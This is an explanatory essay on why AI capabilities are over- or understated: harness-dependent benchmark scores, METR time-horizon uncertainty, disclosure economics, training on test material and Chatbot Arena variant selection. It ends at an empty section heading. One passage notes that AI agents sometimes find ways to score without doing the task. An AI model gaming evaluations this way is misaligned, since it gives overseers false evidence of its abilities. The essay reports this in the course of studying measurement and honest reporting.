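# Why AI capabilities are misreported: incentives of developers, buyers and critics, and institutions for credible estimates

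## What counts as an honest report of what an AI system can do?

To misreport an AI system's capabilities is to describe it as more or less able than the evidence supports, on purpose or by mistake. Investors, customers, regulators and voters act on descriptions of what AI systems can do, but few of them can check those descriptions. They rely on the companies that build AI models, the firms that sell or buy products built on them, consultants, journalists, academics, and critics who doubt or fear the technology. Nearly all of these sources have some stake in how capable AI appears, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't prove them false. Outright lies seem to be uncommon. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan judged in July 2024 that headline claims about new models often mislead, but that the specific test scores behind them are almost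 always correct.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, shows how that can happen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model has and what it remembers between steps. In the standard harness, a minimal one used for every model, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, and its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that used OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories, its best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost.

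Both scores are correct, but they lead to different conclusions when reported alone. The 99.9% suggests that models now learn unfamiliar games at least as well as people do, while the 62.7% suggests that the best model still falls well short on puzzles that people can solve completely. ARC Prize now publishes both, treating one as a comparison of models under identical conditions and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with the support its maker designed for it.

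### The basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. It differs from what the system usually does and from its value to a user. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can lose that label within months.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing time and tuning that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Weak elicitation can make a capable model score badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the benchmark's games. OpenAI's staff found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and dropped the oldest moves once the history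 grew long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old history, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Overclaiming is stating or implying more capability than the evidence supports, and underclaiming is stating or implying less. Both are judged against the evidence available when the statement was made, so a careful estimate that later turns out wrong is neither.

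### Possible, reliable, useful

Whether a system can do a task at all, how reliably it does it, and whether that helps in real work are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about another. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The higher figure is useful to a security team estimating what a patient attacker could do, while the lower one is more relevant to a user who gets one try and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

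Sol scored 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success on 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ of the tasks, or about 96%. The actual figure is far lower because Sol's failures were concentrated on the same tasks, and it failed all four attempts on nearly a third of the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will complete a particular task.

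Some jobs are not worth handing over to an AI system with a success rate below 98%, according to a main contributor to METR's best-known measure, writing in a January note from METR (2026). The same note says that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each level of length, with almost no faulty ones among them. Nobody can currently tell from METR's results whether a system is that reliable.

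A high benchmark score does not show that a system is useful at work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. One organisation's work is a narrow sample, but the gap is unsurprising, since benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and office work often has neither.

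### Misleading without a false statement

A reporter can choose the results. Selective disclosure means publishing true results that flatter and withholding those that do not. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that its rival Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. That is a suspicion and not a finding. The choice of rival matters too. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. Against Turbo, Opus lost on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think this was deliberate, and from personal use thought Claude 3 slightly the better model anyway. (Tuning a model to do well on a particular benchmark is a different problem, benchmark gaming.)

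Test conditions leave even more room for misleading reports. OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for Sol, and a footnote to Astra's score mentioned the different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. The technology news site admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair without the caveat. OpenAI said in the footnote that its settings better match real-world performance. That is a reasonable defence of Astra's own score, since any customer can use the same settings, but it doesn't justify the comparison, because OpenAI had shown in July that those settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The mismatch is all the odder because the improvement is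 enormous either way.

The conditions of a test, including the statistical method, can lower an estimate as well as raise it. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, the combined improvement for people with some expertise was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which sets a much higher bar for significance, and reported no significant effect.

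A report can also mislead by generalizing beyond what was tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. These scores showed that two models failed one test in one harness. The claim that "AI cannot learn an unfamiliar game" extends that result to every other model, every other harness and the future, and later scores contradicted it, with Sol reaching 7.8% in the standard harness and Astra 62.7%. Readers can make the same mistake with academic studies of models that are now out of date. Enthusiasts overgeneralize too. TNW reported that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9%. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, said that it was making no such claim, and that its games have fixed rules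 and closed-ended goals that do not represent the real world.

Withholding a result is the hardest kind of misreporting to detect. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. Until then, anyone who quoted the chart accurately was describing weaker models than METR had already measured. This delay was innocent. METR publishes once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it warns readers that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. But a developer with a reason to withhold results could create the same gap on purpose, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from an innocent delay.

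### How uncertain an honest reporter has to be

Even someone with no stake in the answer would struggle to give a single number for what an AI system can do. The Mythos result is a good example.

METR's measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced it in 2025, defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Averaging the successful attempts gives each task a length. (The average is a geometric mean, which one very slow person distorts less.) METR then gives an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can work through many steps, six runs at each task. Longer tasks generally have lower success rates, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

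p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and METR fits a and b to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is one half, which happens when a = b·log t. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives an 80% chance, so it is not a separate measurement.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The horizon does not imply that the agent can do every two-hour job. The people METR times have little or no background on the task, so the right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and when METR compared them, those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

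For Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one working day to nearly seven. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the main reason: only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. METR computes the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve, and with so few long tasks the estimate varies widely from draw to draw. Estimates for earlier models were also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, and METR's January note states that its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

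The human times are also uncertain. Many long tasks have only an estimated length, because nobody has completed them while being timed. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in task lengths could cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts instead raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

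The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single estimate. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An honest reporter can say with some confidence that horizons have grown very fast, but should say almost nothing about which of two leading models is 20% ahead.

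In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, having already raised the figure above what the long-run trend implied (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, thought the forecast looked much too low. It would be unfair to call this underclaiming, because it was an honest error made in public with the reasoning attached.

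In November, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with new evaluations of public models, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper had put the doubling time at about seven months.

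The results were much weaker on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

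This split is a large part of why measurement is getting harder. If a computer can mark a task automatically, developers can also train models on similar tasks, so success on them may overstate how well a model does elsewhere. Other tasks need expert judges, who cost money and can disagree. METR also needs people willing to spend days on longer tasks to establish how long they take. Human reviewers now have to check even ordinary runs, because an agent sometimes finds a way to score without doing the task.

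There is open disagreement about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison has two problems. Naam derived the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons, and the internal work may include tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. A large gap would probably remain after correcting for both problems, but its exact size is unknown.

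### Who gains from which answer

Because honest people can disagree this much about what an AI system can do, a speaker can often favour an estimate that suits them and still be consistent with the evidence. Whether a high or low estimate suits them depends on who they are and whom they are addressing, and most parties can gain from either.

| Party | Main audience | Possible gain from a high estimate | Possible gain from a low estimate |
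|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, which train AI models | Investors, customers, regulators | Funding, sales, recruits | Lighter rules, fewer safeguards to pay for |
| Vendors, which sell products built on AI | Customers, investors | Sales, a higher valuation | Promises that are easier to keep |
| Companies that buy AI | Shareholders, staff, suppliers | A modern image, a justification for spending or job cuts | A better price, a reason to delay |
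| Consultants and market analysts | Executives, investors | Demand for advice on adopting AI | Demand for advice on projects that failed |
| Journalists | Readers, editors | A dramatic story | A debunking story |
| Academic researchers | Journals, funders, colleagues | Interest in a new application | A publishable failure |
| Sceptics | The public, policymakers | A name for fairness | Vindication, a loyal following |
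| People who warn of danger | Governments, donors, the public | Urgency, funding | A defence against the charge of alarmism |
| Independent evaluators, which test models from outside the developer | Governments, developers, the public | Attention, demand for more testing | Good relations with developers that want reassuring results |

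## Why does competition not force sellers to tell the truth?

The maker of a good product has a strong reason to prove how good it is. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that, in theory, this reason can be enough to make almost every seller reveal the truth, a result economists call unravelling. It depends on conditions that the AI market only partly meets, and it fails for a seller who wants to look weak.

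### The unravelling argument

Suppose the quality of products in a market is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it at no cost. Sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers would find out and could claim their money back. Buyers understand all this and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality and pay 50. Every seller above 50 would then earn more by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, buyers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing too, which lowers the price for silent sellers to 12.5, and so on. In general, if silent sellers receive a price P, only those with quality below P stay silent, and their average quality is P/2. Buyers pay that average, so P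 = P/2, which is true only when P is 0, meaning that every seller except the very worst discloses.

A seller can have reason to disclose quality even without competition. Grossman's example is a single seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller states that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore only has to prove a minimum.

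In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold any piece of evidence about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best policy is to show everything. Milgrom points out that this result depends on a strong assumption, that buyers can verify both the evidence and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

In a second version, the buyer has time to look at only a few of the results. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A sceptic should read a table of benchmark scores at a model's launch in much the same way. Such a reader isn't fooled, but still learns less than the developer knows. This reading also requires knowing which tests the developer ran, and outsiders usually don't.

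### Two ways for silence to survive

The first is a cost of disclosure, which Jovanovic and Verrecchia added to the theory in the early 1980s. Suppose that proving quality costs 10. Let T be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing earns that seller T − 10. Staying silent earns the average quality of the silent sellers, which is T/2. So:

T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20.

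Sellers of quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay them 10. A seller of quality 15 would keep only 5 after paying 10 for proof, so it stays silent. When quality is evenly spread like this, the threshold is twice the cost of proof, and nobody discloses if proof costs 50 or more.

Disclosure can cost a seller much more than the price of running a test, because it can give competitors useful information. Smith counts this as a cost of disclosure in the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and cites research showing that companies often redact the contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator. An AI developer that explains how its model reached a high score may likewise show rivals what to copy.

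Sellers with bad news can also stay silent if some other sellers have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold bad news because investors cannot tell them from managers who have no news. The paper deals with information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not future earnings.

Suppose that half of all sellers have no test result and no way to prove that they have none. Their average quality is 50. Among the other half, those with quality below T stay silent. They make up T/100 of that half, and their average quality is T/2. Buyers pay a silent seller the average of the two groups, weighted by size, and the seller at the threshold must be indifferent between that price and T:

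T = (½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) / (½ + ½ × T/100)

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 100√2 − 100, or about 41.4.

So every tested seller whose product is worth less than about 41 withholds its result, and buyers can't tell it from an untested seller. Even a seller whose product is worthless gets 41 for it. The untested sellers bear the loss, because they also get 41 for products worth 50 on average. Tested sellers can still conceal bad results when the untested group is much smaller. If only a tenth of sellers have no result, the same algebra gives a threshold of about 24.

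Dye's case probably fits AI better than the fixed-cost case. There are many benchmarks, new ones appear all the time, and no developer runs them all, so a missing score is weak evidence of a bad one. Such gaps can have innocent causes, as with METR's delay in publishing its Mythos result.

Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they wait. An AI developer that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has similar reasons to publish disappointing results.

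### When buyers cannot check the claim

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers cannot learn it before paying. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average product. Sellers of the best products won't accept that price, so they leave the market. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good sellers leave. For AI, the model predicts that a vendor who spends heavily on reliability will struggle to recover the money if buyers can't tell its product from a cheaper, less reliable one. The prediction is weaker where customers can try a product on their own work and cancel, and stronger where failures are rare or take months to show up.

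As a partial remedy, Grossman suggests that a seller who can't prove quality can guarantee the outcome instead. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain all their past cases. Similarly, a vendor could charge for an AI customer-service tool only when it resolves a complaint. A guarantee requires an outcome that both sides can observe, and it works less well if the customer's own carelessness can cause the failure.

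Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied statements that are free to make and impossible to verify, which economists call cheap talk. They assume that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased. If the two want similar things, the speaker can convey some information, but only coarsely. In their standard example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a speaker who wants the listener's estimate to be 10 points above the truth can credibly convey only whether the truth is above or below 30. With a bias of 25 points, the speaker can convey nothing. A seller who always prefers a higher estimate also conveys nothing, because sellers of bad products would make whatever statement worked. For AI, this predicts that a rational buyer will ignore a developer's unsupported praise of its own model, while the developer's engineers may still tell each other a good deal about where the model fails.

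Real audiences are more trusting than those in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players predicted this accurately on average. Buyers of AI seldom get such feedback, because the product may change before they learn how far to trust the last claim. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies in a crowded market can gain more users through flattery and signs of trustworthiness than through checkable evidence, and that users come to confuse the two. This argument is theoretical, but the 2021 experiment makes it plausible.

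### How people use honest information about AI

Disclosure rewards good sellers only if buyers act on it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each person decided whether ten skin images showed cancer, whether to approve ten loans, and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. A new pool of systems appeared after every decision, so nobody could stick with a good one.

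The experiment had six main groups, which differed in whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons and whether participants saw each system's test accuracy or no information. The accuracy label was honest but incomplete, because a third of the lemons also scored well on the test. These lemons had poor training data, so their test scores did not carry over to the task. A seventh group faced nine lemons with full disclosure of accuracy and data quality, which together identified the one good system.

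These numbers determine how much the label should help someone who always picks a system with a high test score:

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Expected accuracy, choosing blindly | Expected accuracy, choosing by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

For a person who is right 55% of the time, the label makes delegation worthwhile when six of the ten systems are lemons, but not when nine are.

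The labels did not significantly change how often participants delegated, but they helped participants choose better systems. With three lemons, participants who saw labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than those who did not, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Without labels, participants lost about 39 points per task when the number of lemons rose from three to six, and labels recovered about 25 of those points. These regression estimates suggest that labels offset only part of the loss from doubling the lemons, although Erlei and colleagues write that the labels were strong enough to offset the doubling.

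Under full disclosure, participants could see which system was good, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they lost about 147 points on average, equivalent to roughly five correct answers out of 30.

Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations, but they tested none of these. They also mention risk aversion, which fits the set-up poorly, since a cautious person who believed the label should have preferred a 90% chance of being right to a 55% one. Participants' stated willingness to take risks also did not significantly predict how often they delegated. Each correct answer was worth only about ten pence, so some people may simply have preferred to do the task themselves.

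The sellers in this experiment were simulated and could not choose what to reveal, so the results show only how buyers behave. They are mixed for an honest vendor. Truthful but incomplete information drew users away from bad systems, which rewards quality. But many people were unwilling to use a system much better than themselves even when they had complete information, so underclaiming by sellers can't be the only reason people underuse AI.

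### The asymmetry of proof

The sellers in all these models want to look good. AI developers sometimes want their systems to look weak, for example when a low estimate of a system's abilities would bring lighter regulation, and evidence that a system is weak does not work the same way as evidence that it is strong.

A developer can prove that a model can do something by having the model do it. Doubters can ask for a repeat on new tasks, and if the model is on sale they can run the test themselves. One genuine success shows that the ability exists, but a failure proves much less because better elicitation might bring the ability out, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

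A seller of Grossman's apples can prove that a box holds at least six by taking out six, but to prove that it holds at most six, the seller has to let the buyer empty the box. Nobody can check everything an AI model can do, because there is no complete list of the ways to use it. Testers can only search for a hidden ability, and a serious search needs far more access than a customer has: permission to tune the model on the task, a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, plenty of computing time, and the developer's records of what worked. If the search finds nothing, the claim that the model lacks the ability becomes more credible, but it still depends on a judgment about how good the search was.

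Unravelling stops when developers can prove only a minimum level of ability. Suppose that ability ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and that every developer wants the lowest possible estimate. If developers could prove a maximum at no cost, those with the weakest systems would do so first, and the audience would eventually take silence as a sign of the greatest ability. But because they can prove only a minimum, a system at 90 can match any demonstration by a system at 20, and no demonstration can identify the weaker one. Everyone stays silent, and the audience can do no better than estimate 50 for every system. A system at 90 then looks 40 points weaker than it is. A system at 10 looks 40 points stronger, and even an honest developer cannot correct that impression.

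A regulator could respond by presuming that every system is highly capable until its developer shows otherwise. That gives developers a reason to allow deep testing, though it is hard on those whose systems are weak, because they can never fully prove it. It also makes the tester's independence important, particularly if the developer is paying for the tests. A law that requires developers to publish their results prevents them from withholding what they found, but it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has tested for.

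Most developers address several audiences at once, and a result that pleases investors may alarm a regulator or attract a competitor. Smith's notes cover two models of this from 1990. In Darrough and Stoughton's model, a company wants a high share price but also wants to keep a rival out of its market. If the rival will probably enter anyway, the company has little to lose by disclosing good news, and unravelling returns. If the rival is undecided, the company may withhold the good news. Wagenhofer's model covers any outside party that can harm the company and is more likely to do so after good news. In some cases, the company then discloses only middling results. A developer in that position would withhold its worst scores from investors and its most alarming ones from regulators.

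## When do AI developers overstate their models' abilities?

Developers gain most from looking strong around a launch, when investors, customers and journalists are ranking a new model that few outsiders have tested. The best-known cases of overclaiming happened around launches. Most of the reported scores were real, but they exaggerated the models' abilities because of the test conditions or because the developer left out some trials.

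### What a high estimate is worth

Developers spend heavily on a frontier model before it earns anything, so they need investors who expect it to be among the best. Customers often use public rankings to decide which models to try, and researchers tend to want to work where the strongest models are.

Opinion about a single product can move a listed company's share price within hours. In February 2023, Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after a promotional video showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a telescope wrong. The episode also shows the danger of overclaiming when anyone can check the facts.

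### Generous test settings

Developers decide how to test their own models. They sometimes test rivals' models too, but know less about how to get the best results from them. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% the next day, so readers' impressions of Fable depended on when they opened the page. A score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped and recovered. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was more than a point higher on the page than in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists, and a spokesperson said such adjustments before publication were normal. Because the scores moved in both directions, haste seems a more likely explanation than a deliberate attempt to mislead.

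OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case of a score that customers could not reproduce. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own test of the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, which scored about 10%.

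There are several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing time per question. The two sets of problems may also have differed, with 180 in an earlier version and 290 in a later one. ARC Prize, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, said every version of o3 on sale was smaller than that model. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the commercial model for speed and everyday use. According to a report republished by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

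OpenAI's research chief had also said at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The score was an accurate statement of what the model could do under those conditions. But in April OpenAI gave the same name to a weaker model, and many people naturally assumed that the December score applied to it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a similar gap for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test, where it could run Python code, and 11% in Epoch's. Neither o3 score is exact, because Epoch corrected 123 problems in the three tiers that these tests drew on in June 2026, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

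### Training on test material

If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering answers. Developers train on so much of the web that this can easily happen by accident. OpenAI found such contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It then audited the newer SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Broken tasks can raise scores, but they can also lower them when a faulty test rejects a correct solution.

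A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble those in the test. This is harder to detect than training on the test questions themselves, and less clearly cheating. The most complete evidence of this comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, the most influential ranking of AI models in early 2025.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, so that:

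P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from January 2024 to April 2025 covering two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors' models.

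Their main finding was that the Arena let developers test many versions of a model privately and then publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The researchers identified the anonymous models by asking each one which company had made it, a method that TechCrunch noted isn't foolproof.

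Large developers also got more data. A company that serves its own model receives every request that Arena visitors send to the model, while one whose model runs on a third party's servers may receive only a fifth of them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Private variants explain part of this difference, but the Arena also showed some companies' models far more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. The Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely than proprietary ones to disappear this way.

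To measure how much the Arena data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and had an AI model judge the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
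|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard, a test of Arena-style questions, but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the Arena itself. The objection is fair as to the size of the effect, though ArenaHard results track Arena rankings closely. The experiment also shows only that developers could benefit from training this way, not that any did.

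Cohere's researchers then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models or variants ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could publish the better of each pair would have climbed several places, in the first case without improving the model.

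### How much of the gain is luck?

Suppose a developer submits N variants that are all equally good. Each one's score is its true level plus a random error, because a different set of visitors votes on it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected score of the best variant is:

true level + σ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For N = 27, it is almost exactly 2. Any single variant has about a 2% chance of scoring two or more standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%.

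The gain in points depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its contests, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The reported margins of error for Cohere's identical copies imply a σ of about 11 points.

| Variants tested | m(N) | Expected gain if σ = 6.3 | Expected gain if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
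| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

LMArena's estimate is similar, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues reported much higher but inconsistent figures from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replied, correctly, that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65, far more than voting noise produces, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

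LMArena sees no harm in developers testing several variants, since a good benchmark should help them find their best model. But the variant that wins on the Arena is the one its voters like best, which may not be the most capable or the one customers get. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that had little to do with luck. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which The Verge reported was not the version Meta had released.

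The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If half the votes behind a score were cast after the selection, about half the expected bias is gone, but the launch coverage has already appeared. A dozen points can also affect a model's ranking, since four models placed between identical copies of a Cohere model.

LMArena first answered that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the problem that developers choose which model to release after seeing the scores. LMArena made better points in a longer reply: its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity, and Cohere itself had tested nine variants that year.

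LMArena also said it would mark retired models clearly and state explicitly that everyone may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label its score "provisional" until the score had 2,000 fresh votes. By the calculation above, a developer that stops at ten avoids the label and still gets about three quarters of the gain from luck that testing 27 would give. The plans did not include the main reform that Singh and colleagues wanted, which was to publish every private score permanently.

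### The Erdős claim

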